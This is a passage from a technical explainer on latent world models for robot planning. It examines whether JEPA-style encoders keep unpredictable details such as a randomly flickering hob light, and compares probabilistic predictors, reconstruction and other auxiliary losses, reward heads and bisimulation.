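When predicting several steps ahead, a model that picks a component afresh at each step can produce a robot that is left of the obstacle in one frame, right of it in the next and then left again. Huang therefore picks one component for the whole predicted sequence. This suits a robot that commits to one side of an obstacle, but works less well for a flickering light, because a coin-toss light has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories over ten steps, far more than a handful of components can cover. Only the light's final state matters for a goal image, so this limitation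 could be acceptable for the kitchen robot.

Flow matching needs no list. Training takes a vector of random noise n and the real next latent state z′, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

z_τ = (1 − τ)n + τz′

where τ is a random fraction between 0 and 1. The network receives this point, τ, the current latent state and the actions, and learns to output the direction z′ − n. To make a prediction, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the network's directions in small steps until it arrives at a possible next state. Different noise leads to different futures. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, and Huo, Song and Luo (2026), in *Flow-JEPA*, both build JEPA world models with predictors of this kind.

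Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, describes a model with no separate latent variable. (VJEPA stands for "variational JEPA" and is a different model from Meta's V-JEPA 2.) Its predictor outputs a distribution over the next latent state, which in the experiments is a single Gaussian, and its loss is

E[−ln p(z′ | z)] + β KL(q(z′ | x′) ‖ N(0, I))

where z is the current latent state, x′ is the next observation, and N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian. Here the information penalty applies to everything that a latent state records about its own image, and not just to the part that the model can't predict.

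### What it costs to keep the light

In a deterministic model, recording the coin-toss light gives a squared error 1 higher than recording a predictable feature of equal variance, such as the position of the untouched pan. With a latent variable u, the error falls to 0 because u can encode the light's next state. A coin toss contains ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information, so the penalty is β × 0.693. The pan's position adds no error or penalty in either model, because it can be predicted without u. If β is 0.1, replacing the light with the pan lowers the loss by 1 in the deterministic model and by 0.07 in the latent-variable model. The incentive to drop the light is then about fourteen times weaker, but it remains. At β = 0, the two features give equal loss, so there is still no incentive to prefer the light.

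The other losses can be worked out in the same way.

| Predictor and training loss | Extra loss for the coin-toss light, compared with a predictable feature |
|---|---|
| One output, squared error | 1 |
| Latent variable, squared error and information penalty | up to β × 0.693 |
| Single Gaussian, log-likelihood | 2.31 |
| Two-component mixture, log-likelihood | 0.693 |
| Flow matching | about 1.02 |

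The losses have different units, so their sizes can't be compared across rows, but every entry is positive. A mixture gives each state of the light a probability of one half, which adds −ln ½ ≈ 0.693 to the loss. A single Gaussian has to cover both states, which adds ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.31 if each state has a spread of 0.1 around its centre.

The flow-matching figure builds on a result that Feng and colleagues prove in order to show that the noise in their training signal has a limit. For a completely unpredictable Gaussian feature of variance 1, the remaining error at fraction τ is 1/((1 − τ)² + τ²), which averages to π/2 ≈ 1.57 over τ. The same calculation, done numerically for a feature that is +1 or −1, gives about 1.02. A fully predictable feature leaves no error, because the network can compute both z′ and n from its inputs. So although flow matching lets the predictor represent both outcomes,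 dropping the light still lowers the training loss.

Weakening the incentive to discard the light is useful if another part of the training rewards keeping it. Suppose an added reward term lowers the loss by 0.3 when the encoder keeps the light. If keeping it raises the rest of the loss by 1 with a deterministic predictor but only 0.07 with a latent variable, the same reward term could fail with the former and succeed with the latter.

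The latent variable also changes which unpredictable features add least to the loss. In the deterministic model, the light and a leaf's random flutter each add 1 at equal variance. With a latent variable and β = 0.1, the yes-or-no light adds 0.07, while a continuous Gaussian feature like the flutter adds about 0.20 because u has to describe it in finer detail. An encoder that had run out of predictable things to record would therefore do better to add the light than the flutter. It is doubtful that encoders ever run out. In Pendharkar's experiments, a much larger latent state barely helped, though those models had deterministic predictors.

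A model can also learn to ignore its latent variable. Reporting the light's state perfectly isn't quite the cheapest option, because a slightly unreliable u reveals less and so incurs a smaller penalty. If u is right with probability r, the total cost is

1 − (2r − 1)² + β [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

At β = 0.1 the best r is almost exactly 1. At β = 1.5 it is about 0.89, and from β = 2 upwards it is 0.5, so u carries no information and the predictor outputs the average again. This threshold is much lower for a faint feature. If the light moves its component by only ±0.1, because other features account for most of the variation, u carries no information from β = 0.02 upwards. Huang reports a related tuning problem with VJEPA, where too strong a penalty makes the latent states collapse and too weak a penalty makes the predicted uncertainty unreliable.

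The latent variable u also carries no information if the encoder has dropped the light, since there is then nothing about the light left to encode. In both cases the average KL term is close to zero, so an engineer needs a probe on the encoder's output to tell them apart. If the probe detects the light, lowering β may help; otherwise, changing β is unlikely to bring it back. For a mixture, Huang computes an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.12, and weights of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 give 2.41. Huang warns that this counts the components in use, several of which may describe the same future.

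Some older world models have random latent states that retain a lot of visual detail. PlaNet and its successor Dreamer, two models for reinforcement learning, divide the latent state into a deterministic and a random part, but they also train a decoder to reconstruct the image from both parts. Leaving out the light then adds pixel error, and if this error exceeds the information penalty, training favors keeping the light. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 world model also relies on reconstruction, since its mixture density network predicts the latent states of an image autoencoder. The success of these models therefore isn't evidence that a latent variable would preserve detail without reconstruction.

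### What the experiments test

The most direct test of this argument would be to train a JEPA with a latent variable on Pendharkar's coin-toss patch and probe its encoder. Pendharkar's study included no such model. The published experiments on VJEPA, Flow-JEPA, EpicWorldModel and MDN-VJEPA cover different kinds of uncertainty, and only some involve random outcomes.

VJEPA's experiment is about noise in the observations. Each observation is a list of 20 numbers that combines a four-number signal, which rotates steadily, with a distractor that drifts at random. The latent state has only four numbers, so it can't hold everything. Huang trained linear models and applied linear probes, which in the JEPA-type models used the predicted state. At the highest noise level, the probe explained 93% of the signal's variance and 18% of the distractor's for a deterministic JEPA, compared with 87% and 25%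 for VJEPA. At half that noise level, neither model's predictions contained a measurable trace of the distractor.

In this experiment, discarding the distractor counts as success. The same figures are discouraging for an engineer who needs the discarded feature, because a probabilistic predictor recovered very little of it. The distractor was also far from random, keeping 90% of its value from one step to the next, but the models still used most of their limited space for the signal, which was more predictable.

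Huang also proves that, under certain conditions, a latent state that suffices for predicting future latent states also suffices for choosing the best action, so the model doesn't need to reconstruct images. One condition is that the cost of an outcome can be computed from the latent states. This condition fails if the encoder drops the hob light, because a pot on a hot ring and a pot on a cold one then have the same latent state but different costs.

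Huo and colleagues also tested Flow-JEPA with image noise. They compared it with LeWM on four simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each, first on clean images and then with a patch of noise added to the background. The patch didn't cover the robot or the relevant objects, or change how anything moved. Average success rose from 86% with LeWM to 92% with Flow-JEPA on clean images, and from 67% to 86% on noisy ones. The largest gain was on PushT with noise, from 58% to 90%. For that task, they froze an encoder already trained with a deterministic predictor, so the gain can't have come from a latent state that kept more detail. The new predictor is more robust when noise shifts the latent state it starts from. Unlike LeWM's predictor, it uses flow matching and predicts the whole sequence at once instead of step by step, but Huo and colleagues did not test these two changes separately.

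EpicWorldModel addresses hidden state, meaning parts of the scene that are fixed but out of view. A robot looking for a fridge may not know whether it is on the left or right, and a deterministic model will predict wherever the fridge usually stood in the training data. Feng and colleagues sample several futures and add a bonus for plans whose sampled futures differ widely, so that the robot goes and looks. In a large maze with a restricted view, success reached 86%, compared with 64.5% for LeWM. Their headline gain of up to 22% comes from this result. In a maze with a more complicated robot, the gain over LeWM was only a few points.

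Part of the maze result comes from extra computation. EpicWorldModel can use 20 network evaluations for each candidate plan, where LeWM uses one. When Feng and colleagues gave LeWM 20 times as many candidates, its score rose to 74.0%. With comparable computation, EpicWorldModel scored 76.5% without the exploration bonus and 83.5% with it. These figures come from single runs, and the 2.5-point gap between LeWM and EpicWorldModel without the bonus is too small to credit to the flow-matching predictor. Most of the remaining advantage seems to come from the bonus.

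In a second set of trials, in simulated kitchens, the bonus again helped, and the flow-matching predictor helped more than it had in the first set. When less than half of the target was visible at the start, LeWM succeeded in none of 6 attempts, the flow-matching model without the bonus in 1, and the same model with the bonus in 5. When the target was almost fully visible, they succeeded in 10, 21 and 19 of 22 attempts, respectively. The predictor thus helped most when little was hidden, while the bonus helped the robot find targets it mostly couldn't see. All the models shared one frozen encoder, so none of these gains came from a change in what the encoder kept.

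A hidden fridge is also easier for the encoder than a random light. Once the camera has seen the fridge, its position helps to predict later images, so training encourages the encoder to record it. The bonus could cause problems when features are truly random. Huang's *VJEPA* paper describes the "noisy TV" thought experiment, in which an agent rewarded for novelty never stops watching static. If the encoder keeps the hob light, the light's flickering makes sampled futures differ too, and the bonus could favour plans that leave the robot watching the hob.

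Of the four models, only MDN-VJEPA was tested on inherently random outcomes. Huang reports that it closely recovers the known probabilities in simulations where the future branches, and that planning on the full mixture leads to substantially better decisions than planning on its average. These findings are about the predictor. According to Huang, the mixture keeps distinct futures apart, while the JEPA objective preserves the information needed for prediction, but that objective is also what discards the coin-toss light.

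### Planning over several futures

Sampling several futures for each candidate action sequence multiplies the computation needed for planning. In one set of trials, V-JEPA 2-AC's planner tried 8,000 candidates for each movement. Sampling ten futures for each candidate would require 80,000 rollouts, and flow matching needs several network evaluations per rollout. Huo and colleagues timed 50 clean PushT attempts at 43 seconds with eight flow steps and 112 seconds with 32, and the extra steps did not improve success. Some tasks may need only a few samples. When Feng and colleagues varied the number of futures per candidate between two and ten in their maze, success changed by at most 5.5 points.

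Rare outcomes require more sampled futures. If the light is lit one time in ten, five samples all miss the lit state 59% of the time, ten miss it 35% of the time, and 30 miss it 4% of the time. A mixture predictor has an advantage because it can list the lit state with its probability, so the planner doesn't have to rely on sampling to find it.

Several futures don't always change the plan. With squared distance, the average over futures is

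E‖z′ − z_g‖² = ‖E[z′] − z_g‖² + total variance of z′

If the variance is the same whatever the robot does, the second term adds the same amount to every plan, and the planner chooses as if it had used only the average. Huang proves a general version of this for Gaussian predictions. This applies to the hob light, which switches on and off regardless of the robot's actions. Even a perfect sampler of the light's future states would leave the ranking of plans unchanged under the usual squared-distance cost. The samples help only if the cost penalizes a pot on a lit ring more than it penalizes the pot's position and the lit ring separately, for instance by counting a lit ring only when the pot is on it. The planner can then rank waiting with the pot in the air as safer than lowering it.

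A planner must also not choose the latent variable itself. Let c(a, u) be the cost of a plan a when the outcome is u. The planner should find

min over a of E_u[c(a, u)]

and not

min over a and u of c(a, u)

The second expression assumes the outcome will be whichever one suits the plan. In the kitchen robot example, an optimiser that can set u will set it to "dark" and lower the pot.

An extension of VJEPA called Bayesian JEPA comes close to this mistake. It multiplies the predicted distribution of the next latent state by a second distribution, centred on the goal, and Huang suggests that the planner sample or optimise the latent state under the product. Suppose the prediction for the light is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the goal distribution is a Gaussian with mean −1 (dark) and variance 0.25. The product has mean −0.8, which implies that the light will probably be dark,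 although nothing has made that more likely. Huang's gradient-based planning algorithm avoids this because it adjusts only the actions and scores the future that the dynamics model predicts for them.

A milder form of the problem arises when a planner scores each candidate on a single random future. Huang defines the planning objective as an expected cost, but the sampling algorithm in the same paper draws one future for each action sequence and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. Suppose a safe plan always has a cost of 0.2, while a risky plan has a cost of 0 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. If the candidates include 150 near-copies of the risky plan, at least one will almost certainly draw the cost of 0, and the planner will pick it over the safe plan. Flow-JEPA also makes one draw per candidate, which probably does little harm in its four tasks because their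 outcomes are nearly deterministic. Feng and colleagues average the goal distance over the sampled futures, which reduces this bias, but with only a few samples a risky plan can still look good by chance. Where one bad outcome is much worse than the rest, as with a pot on a lit ring, Huang notes that the planner can instead minimise a measure of risk, such as the average cost of the worst few futures.

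## Reconstruction and other auxiliary training losses

None of these predictors trains the encoder to keep the hob light rather than a predictable feature, but an auxiliary loss can. During training, the engineer connects an extra network to the latent state and trains it on a task that requires the missing detail, such as redrawing the camera image. Errors on that task then change the encoder too. The engineer removes the extra network before planning, so each candidate plan takes no longer to evaluate. However, training takes more computation, and the latent state has to hold more information.

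### Adding a decoder

For a JEPA with a decoder D, a network that turns a latent state back into an image, the combined loss is

L = E[ ‖g(f(xₜ), aₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + γ ‖D(f(xₜ)) − xₜ‖² ] + λR

The second term is the reconstruction loss, weighted by γ. It protects unpredictable detail because the decoder redraws the image the encoder has just received instead of forecasting a future one. The light is visibly lit or dark in that image, even if its state was unpredictable. If the latent state omits the light, the decoder can't reliably redraw it. This is why reconstruction kept every feature in Pendharkar's experiments, including the coin toss.

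Whether a reconstruction loss protects a feature depends on which image the decoder must produce. Some models decode the predicted latent state and compare the result with the next frame. If a light is on or off at random at each step, with equal probability, the decoder's best prediction is a half-lit light, and the error is the same whether or not the latent state records the light's current value. To protect exogenous features such as this light, the decoder should reconstruct the current image from the current latent state.

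With a decoder added, the prediction error still falls when the encoder omits the light. Training favors keeping the light only if doing so lowers the weighted reconstruction term by more than it raises the prediction error.

### Why a small light counts for little

The light's area and contrast determine how much the reconstruction term falls. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a light of 4 by 4 pixels covers 16 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.032%. If the light's brightness is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a decoder with no information about the light's state does best by drawing it at 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 on each of the 16 pixels, or 4 in total, which averages to about 0.00008 per pixel over the whole image.

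A tea towel of 60 by 60 pixels produces the same total error if its brightness varies by 0.033, a change that few people would notice. The towel's exact shade therefore affects the loss as much as the light does. Contrast matters even more than area because the error is squared. If the light changes the brightness of its pixels by only 0.2, the total falls from 4 to 0.16. A light that is seldom lit also contributes less error. If it is lit one time in ten, the total at full contrast is 1.44.

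These figures determine how large γ has to be. Recording the coin-toss light in one component of the latent state with unit variance raises the prediction error by 1. To offset this, γ must exceed about 12,500 if the reconstruction loss is averaged over pixels, but only 0.25 if it is summed. Averaging the prediction error over the components of the latent state also reduces the γ required. With 192 components, a pixel-averaged reconstruction loss needs a γ of only about 65. A published weight of 1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the code sums or averages each loss.

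Pendharkar's patch is an easy case by this measure because it covered 6.25% of the image in the main environment, nearly 200 times the hob light's share. Reconstruction's success with the patch therefore doesn't show that it will keep a detail as small as the light.

One obvious remedy is to give the light's pixels more weight in the reconstruction loss. A weight of 3,136 on each of its 16 pixels makes them together count as much as a whole unweighted image. The engineer can mark the light's position once if the camera is fixed, but if the camera moves, something has to find the light in every frame, and by then it may be easier to train the encoder directly on the labels "lit" and "dark". Weighting also protects only the details that somebody thought to list. A less demanding version uses a second decoder to reconstruct a 32 by 32 pixel crop around the hob controls, where the light's share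 of the pixels rises to 1.6%.

A perceptual loss needs no list. It passes the real image and the decoded one through a pretrained vision network and compares the resulting features. These features respond to edges and shapes, so a large, faint change of shade may count for less than it does in pixels. But the loss misses any difference that the features don't capture. If they barely differ between the lit and dark kitchens, the decoder can still get the light wrong with little penalty. Before any training, the engineer can check for this with the staged pairs of photographs, by comparing the perceptual distance between the lit and dark images with the distance caused by a harmless change, such as a different towel.

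### LeWorldModel with and without a decoder

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested the combined loss in its simplest setting. Their model, LeWM, normally trains on two terms: the squared error of the predicted latent state and an anti-collapse regulariser called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto many random directions (1,024 by default) and penalises each projection for departing from a standard bell curve. The encoder turns each 224 by 224 image into 192 numbers. The encoder and predictor together have 15 million parameters and train in a few hours on a single GPU.

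When Maes and colleagues added a decoder and a reconstruction loss, success on PushT fell from 96.0% (± 2.8) to 86.0% (± 7.5). They suggest that the decoder may make the encoder record visual details that don't matter for control. If each figure averages three training runs, as in their main results, the gap is about twice its standard error, which is only weak evidence of harm.

PushT is also a task in which a decoder has little to restore. The block is large, and both it and the disc move only because of the agent's actions. Even when LeWM is trained without a decoder, linear probes recover the positions of the block and disc from its latent state with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. The extra loss could therefore add irrelevant detail to the latent state but little missing information.

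The same model has clearer gaps in a simulated task where an arm moves a cube. Even a nonlinear probe recovered the cube's rotation about the vertical axis with a correlation of only 0.16, and the gripper's with 0.21. A world model built on the pretrained encoder DINOv2 reached 0.92 for the gripper but only 0.30 for the cube. This task would have been a better test of reconstruction, but the published ablation covers only PushT.

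In another test relevant to indicator lights, Maes and colleagues abruptly changed an object's colour partway through an episode and measured the jump in LeWM's prediction error. In three environments, the colour change caused no statistically significant jump, whereas suddenly moving objects to random places caused a clear one. If the latent state had given much weight to colour, the colour change should have produced a large error too. Colours presumably stayed fixed in the training data, so training did little to make the encoder record them.

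To see what the frozen latent states contain, Maes and colleagues also trained a separate decoder on them, without affecting the encoder. The decoded images showed the layout of the scene well but lost finer details such as the gripper's angle. Because such a decoder also trains on pixel error, a convincing image is weak evidence that the latent state retains a small light, and a probe for the light is a better test.

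### Taking the decoder out of Dreamer

Dreamer normally trains with a decoder, so researchers have run the opposite experiment and removed it. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, write the loss of its third version, DreamerV3, as

L = β₁L_recon + β₂L_aux + β₃L_dyn + β₄L_rep

L_recon is the reconstruction loss on the present image. L_aux is the error in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The last two terms, L_dyn and L_rep, compare the random part of the latent state before and after the model receives the image. L_dyn adjusts the prediction to match what the model infers from the image, and L_rep adjusts the inference to match the prediction, so L_rep is the term that discourages the encoder from recording details the model did not predict.

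Hauri and Zenke replaced L_recon with a JEPA-style term. They added a network that predicts the embedding of the next image, a vector the encoder computes from that image alone. Training maximises the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors. They tested the agent, Dreamer-CDP, in Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. The Crafter score gives extra credit for achievements that an agent rarely reaches.

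Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% and DreamerV3 14.5%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). But Dreamer-CDP earned a lower cumulative reward, 9.8 compared with 11.7. If both averages come from seven runs, a similar test on the rewards gives p of roughly 0.03, so the evidence for the lower reward is stronger than for the higher score. The DreamerV3 figures also come from earlier publications, not from new runs alongside Dreamer-CDP.

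With neither reconstruction nor the replacement, the score fell to 3.2%. Dreamer-CDP's score also fell, to 12.7%, when Hauri and Zenke stopped reward prediction from shaping the rest of the model. Latent world models for planning usually have no reward signal, so Dreamer-CDP's result may overstate how well they would work without a decoder.

NE-Dreamer makes a similar replacement. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) use a transformer to predict the embedding of the next image from the history of latent states and actions. The loss rewards correlation between each predicted component and the matching real one, and penalises correlation between different components. NE-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3 on each of four DeepMind Lab tasks, in which an agent explores rooms in first-person view and has to remember what it saw.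 On 20 standard control tasks, the two were about equal.

Nearly all the gain disappeared when Bredis and colleagues kept the transformer but had it match the embedding of the present image instead of a future one. They also trained decoders on the frozen latent states of each agent. In the examples they show, a relevant object appears in the pictures decoded from Dreamer's latent states and then fades, although the scene hasn't changed, while NE-Dreamer's latent states preserve it. A few pictures are limited evidence, but they are a reminder that training with reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latent state keeps an object the task depends on. The objects in these rooms persist, so remembering them helps to predict later images, whereas remembering a coin-toss light does not. Bredis and colleagues say that their tasks are hard because of long-term structure rather than fine visual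 detail, and that it remains open whether methods like theirs can match reconstruction where fine detail matters.

### Reconstruction without reward

In both of those studies, the reward helped to train the world model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Dreamer without that help. Each agent explored with no task, guided by one of 24 artificial motives, such as seeking states that the model predicts badly. The researchers then trained a policy for a real task inside the model's imagined futures and tested it. During exploration, the task's reward could train a separate reward predictor but couldn't change the world model.

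The three versions were DreamerV3, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. Like NE-Dreamer, R2-Dreamer has no decoder. It uses the same kind of correlation loss to align the current latent state with the encoder's embedding of the current image.

Reconstruction generally did best when the agents learned from images. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best combination used DreamerV3 and reached 51% of the performance of an agent trained with reward. After a further 500,000 steps of training with reward, the best DreamerV3 agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one trained from scratch. On a set of walking tasks, DreamerV3 worked well with most motives when the input was a camera image, but R2-Dreamer was strong when the input was joint readings. Reconstruction was also not the best option in Craftax with the family of motives that reward an agent for learning distinguishable skills.

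Keller and colleagues caution that they compared whole training strategies and did not isolate the loss, since the three versions also have different auxiliary networks and loss scales. Their results and the earlier ones still fit the explanation that a model without a decoder can learn from reward which details to keep, and that a decoder becomes more valuable when there is no reward. NE-Dreamer beat DreamerV3 when both models learned from reward and generally did worse when neither did. The environments also differed, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

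None of the three Dreamer studies includes a probe for a small, exogenous detail, but arithmetic suggests that DreamerV3's training loss slightly favours keeping one. Bredis and colleagues and Keller and colleagues use 64 by 64 images and give L_rep a weight of 0.1. At that size the hob light covers about 1.3 pixels. If the decoder's output is a Gaussian with variance 1, missing the light in a greyscale image adds about 0.16 to the loss, while recording a coin toss adds at most 0.1 × 0.693 ≈ 0.07 through L_rep. Keeping the light therefore lowers the total loss, but by so little that training could easily stop before the encoder has learned to record it.

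### When redrawing noise hurts

The noise experiment in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* shows, conversely, the damage from reconstructing irrelevant detail. The task was to steer a point to a target position. The models received lists of numbers rather than images, with some numbers derived from the point's position and velocity and others random. One model predicted the latent state three steps ahead. The other decoded its prediction and had to match the future list of numbers. The researchers use "noise level" to mean the weight of the random numbers in the second model's loss.

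Latent prediction had its largest advantage when the point was about 25 planning decisions from its goal, while the two models did equally well on short, easy tasks. Reconstructing details such as leaves and carpet textures can therefore hurt planning.

However, the experiment is a poor guide to how an auxiliary decoder would perform. Its decoder had to predict future inputs rather than reconstruct present ones, so it could not get the random numbers right. The second model also used its decoder for planning and compared predicted inputs with the goal's inputs, including the random numbers, whereas with an auxiliary decoder the planner still compares latent states. The damage could therefore come from the training, the noisy comparison or both.

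The paper's theory does help to explain what a latent state leaves out. It builds a matrix that records how often each observation follows each other one, scaled by how common they are. The smallest error that a latent state with k numbers can achieve is then the sum of the squared singular values from number k + 1 onwards. For a light that flips with probability p, the matrix is

[ 1 − p  p ; p  1 − p ]

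with singular values 1 and |1 − 2p|. The first is the same for every feature, and the second measures how much there is to gain by recording the light. At p = 0.01 it is 0.98. At p = 0.5 it is 0, so by this standard a latent state loses nothing by omitting a coin-toss light, however many numbers it has. Pendharkar's finding that a much larger latent state barely helped is what this would predict.

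### Predicting how the image changed

Several newer losses try to keep the benefits of reconstruction without drawing pixels. MotionJEPA, from Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, trains the latent states of two consecutive images to reveal what changed between them. One extra network, h, encodes the difference between the two images. Another, k, estimates that code from the two latent states:

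dₜ = h(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

d̂ₜ = k(f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊₁))

The full loss adds three terms to the usual prediction error:

0.5 ‖dₜ − d̂ₜ‖² + 0.25 SIGReg(z) + 2 SIGReg(d)

where z stands for the latent states and d for the difference codes. The last term stops h from giving every difference the same code. The method needs no labels, not even a record of the robot's actions.

Because k receives both latent states, it only has to detect an exogenous change, such as the light switching on, rather than predict it. The encoder processes one image at a time, so it can supply this information only by recording whether the light is on in each image.

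Karmann and colleagues built three simple games to test the method. They trained nonlinear probes on the latent states and divided each probe's squared error by the error from always guessing the average, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. In Pong, the features were a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing scoreboard.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
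| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| LeWM with SIGReg over batch and time together, tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Action prediction | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

A probe could locate the ball fairly well from an encoder with random weights, but not at all after LeWM was trained with its default settings, so training had removed the information. LeWM's error was 0.999 and MotionJEPA's was 0.005, but this gap overstates the advantage of the new loss, because tuning LeWM's settings reduced its error to 0.163, and a small change to how it applies SIGReg reduced it to 0.012. Tuning helped much less in the other two games. The best tuned alternative had an average error of about 0.3 in one and 0.28 in the other, while MotionJEPA, which used the same settings in all three games, had 0.06 and 0.02.

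All three games are deterministic, so the ball, unlike the hob light, is predictable in principle. The experiment shows a bias toward slow features. A model can easily predict a scoreboard that hardly changes from the start, but it can predict a ball only after learning how the ball moves and bounces. MotionJEPA corrects this bias. Its mechanism gives reason to hope that it also retains random details, such as the result of a coin toss, but this is untested.

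That hope has limits. SIGReg forces the difference codes to vary but doesn't specify which changes they record, so the networks h and f can both omit the light without raising the loss if enough other things change to fill the code. This is more likely in a kitchen, with its hands, steam and shadows, than in Karmann and colleagues' games, which contain only a handful of moving features. If the light flips once in a hundred steps, 99 out of a hundred difference images don't show it, and it has to be protected mainly by the ordinary JEPA bias toward slow features. Details that change visibly and fairly often should benefit the most.

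The predictor can still lose details that the encoder retains. MotionJEPA's error for the ball rose from 0.005 to 0.122 after five predicted steps. Karmann and colleagues also report better planning in four control environments with distracting backgrounds, but the backgrounds were static, so this again tests slow features rather than random ones.

### Predicting the action

Another substitute trains a network to work out, from two consecutive latent states, which action the robot took between them:

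‖q(f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊₁)) − aₜ‖²

An encoder trained to predict actions has to record whatever reveals the action. In Karmann and colleagues' tests, the action-prediction model SMWM recorded the bats, which the agent controls, but nothing about the ball or the scoreboard. In their golf game, where the player steers the ball, it recorded the ball and lost every other feature they probed.

This selectivity is useful when the rest of the scene is noise. AVL-JEPA, which also predicts the action taken, raised success on PushT under noise from 15.3% to 81.5%. The large gain makes sense because noise doesn't help identify the action, so the encoder can discard it. On clean images, predicting the action may not help. When Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model with an action-prediction term among its seven losses, the best weight they found for that term on PushT was zero.

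A hob light that other people control doesn't help to identify the robot's action either, so the encoder can discard it along with the noise. Pendharkar's encoders did so when the agent acted at random. A detail that the robot controls can also be lost if something else in the picture already reveals the action. If the robot turns the knob itself, the movement of its arm is enough to identify the action, so the encoder can still discard the light. Karmann and colleagues add that action prediction may fail when an action takes effect only after a delay, as when a pan heats up long after the knob has turned. Action prediction is therefore best suited to details that respond at once and reveal something about the action that the arm's movement doesn't.

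### Predicting every patch

V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, adds a dense prediction loss that covers visible patches as well as hidden ones. When the light is in a visible patch, it can be predicted directly from the input, so encoding it no longer raises the prediction error. Each patch also has its own term in the loss, so the model doesn't have to fit the light into a single vector that represents the whole image. This should help the model keep small, local details such as edges, positions and the state of a switch.

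But the targets in dense prediction are still latent states. If the encoder that computes them gives the same output for a lit and a dark patch, the model can match the target perfectly without recording whether the patch is lit. A pixel decoder avoids this problem because its target is the camera image. Dense prediction can sharpen and localise details that an encoder has begun to record, but it can't guarantee that the encoder will recover a detail it has dropped.

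Sometimes an earlier layer of the encoder still contains the detail. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* tests this on PushT with a world model that normally uses the twelfth layer of a vision transformer. When the researchers joined the third layer's output to the twelfth's, success at the shortest planning distance rose from 64.0% to 77.3%. Doubling the size of the latent state by repeating the twelfth layer gave only 68.0%, so most of the gain came from information in the earlier layer. Before adding any loss, an engineer can run the probe for the light on each layer. If the probe succeeds on an early layer, using that layer's output may take less work than retraining the encoder.

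## Encoders trained on rewards, tasks or language

A reconstruction loss weights the hob light by its size and contrast, and a loss on image differences weights it by how often it changes. Neither loss takes into account that the light shows whether it is safe to lower the pot. An engineer can give the encoder this information by training it to predict rewards or good actions, giving it the task as an input, or aligning its latent states with text. Such training can preserve even a tiny light, as long as the image resolves it. However, it needs information that raw video doesn't contain, and the encoder may still drop any detail that the rewards, tasks or captions leave out.

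### Predicting rewards and values

Reward grounding adds a reward head, a small network ρ that estimates the reward from the latent state and the action. The loss becomes

L + η E[(ρ(f(xₜ), aₜ) − rₜ)²]

where L is the model's usual loss, rₜ is the reward at time t and η is a weight. Suppose the kitchen robot earns +1 for lowering the pot onto a cold ring, −1 for lowering it onto a hot one and 0 for anything else. If the latent state omits the light, and the light is lit half the time, the head's best estimate for every lowering is 0, with a squared error of 1. An encoder that keeps the light removes this error.

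Whether this is enough depends on how often the robot lowers a pot. If it does so in one of every 50 recorded steps, keeping the light reduces the added term by only η/50. In a deterministic model, keeping a coin-toss light raises the prediction error by 1, so η must exceed 50. With a latent variable and β = 0.1, the increase is about 0.07, and an η of 3.5 is enough. The light's size in the image doesn't affect either figure.

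The recordings also have to contain mistakes. If a careful cook made them, the reward was +1 every time the pot was lowered, and the head can predict that without information about the light. Labels on 2% of transitions were enough in Pendharkar's experiment, but every label there revealed the feature. Mistakes are dangerous on a real hob, so a person can instead label recorded images by whether lowering the pot at that moment would have been safe.

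Often the reward comes only at the end of a task. A value head can still learn from it, because it estimates the discounted sum of all later rewards. Training pushes its output v towards

rₜ + γ v(f(xₜ₊₁))

where γ is slightly below 1. Kim orders world models along a spectrum from those that reproduce the image faithfully to those that keep only what they need to compute values, and puts MuZero, a game-playing system, and TD-MPC2, a control system, near the second end. If the robot will lower the pot in k steps regardless of the light, the difference in value between lit and dark shrinks by a factor of γᵏ(1 − 2p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that the light flips at each step. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, 74% of the difference remains ten steps before the lowering. For a coin-toss light, none remains even one step before, so only the images from the moment of lowering teach the encoder about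 the light.

Another option is to predict the physical state. PSG-JEPA, the model in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026), has one training head that links each latent state to the robot's physical state and another that links pairs of latent states to physical changes. Like an auxiliary decoder, these heads are used only during training. Robots already record their own joint positions, but someone would have to label the hob light. Unlike reward labels, physical-state labels don't require failed attempts.

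### Bisimulation

Bisimulation specifies which states an encoder should keep apart. Two states are alike if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar next states. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, give the distance between states z and z′ as

d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ W₁(P(· | z), P(· | z′))

Here r(z) is the average reward that the robot's policy earns in state z, P(· | z) is the distribution of the next state under that policy, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

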